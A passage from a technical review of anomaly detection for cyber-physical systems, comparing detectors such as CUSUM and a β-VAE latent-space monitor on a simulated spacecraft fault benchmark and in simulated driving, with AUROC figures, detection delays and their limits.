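| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Ensemble disagreement was barely better than reconstruction error here. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, but this version measured distance between readings rather than codes, so it did not test the 2018 proposal.

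The delays are hard to compare because the thresholds were not set to the same false-alarm rate. The next-state detector's threshold was the highest score on normal validation data, which made its alarms very late, while most others used a high percentile. Frequent false alarms can also make a delay look short.

One fault replaced each reading with a reading from up to ten steps earlier. Each of these readings is normal in itself, so a detector that checks one state at a time has nothing abnormal to detect. The best AUROC was 0.70. The window statistics raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC was only 0.53, so many of these alarms were probably due to chance.

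The fault most relevant to early warning developed gradually, making the spacecraft respond more and more strongly to its controls over 200 steps. The next-state detector was best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its average delay was 326 of a possible 334 steps, so it probably never raised an alarm in most runs. The window statistics had an AUROC of 0.80 and a delay of 81 steps, by which time the fault had reached about 40% of its full strength.

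Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do well on this fault. CUSUM may have done poorly overall partly because landing shifts the readings even when nothing is wrong. The benchmark covers one simulated task without camera images, and it did not apply CUSUM to the autoencoder's error or to any other detector's scores.

### Following a repaired score over time

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tracked a score computed from the code over time. A β-VAE is a VAE with a heavier penalty on its codes, which encourages each number in the code to respond to a different feature of the scene. From a code of 30 numbers, they selected the five that varied most with rain and brightness. The anomaly score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distributions for these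 five numbers and a standard normal distribution.

The monitor then converts the scores into p-values, computes a betting martingale from the last 20 and feeds the result into CUSUM, much like Cai and Koutsoukos's second detector. It has the same weakness, which is that neighbouring frames are not independent evidence.

In simulated driving, the monitor detected a sudden increase in rain, a sudden increase in brightness, both together, and an unfamiliar road. Separate totals for individual numbers in the code also helped identify the cause. In the rain test, for example, the rain total crossed its threshold but the brightness total did not. On the unfamiliar road, neither total crossed its threshold, although the main monitor raised an alarm.

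*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) applies a similar bet and CUSUM to a score more closely tied to the input's meaning, which reflects how much each part of the input contributes to the network's prediction. Neither method forecasts future values of its score.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also changed the weather in a single step, so their results don't show how soon code distance would reveal a slow drift. A direct test would gradually warm a system like the pump and compare when code distance and reconstruction error raise alarms at the same false-alarm rate. It would also need to include harmless drifts, because a hot afternoon moves the pump's code in the same direction as a failing bearing, and code distance alone can't distinguish the two.
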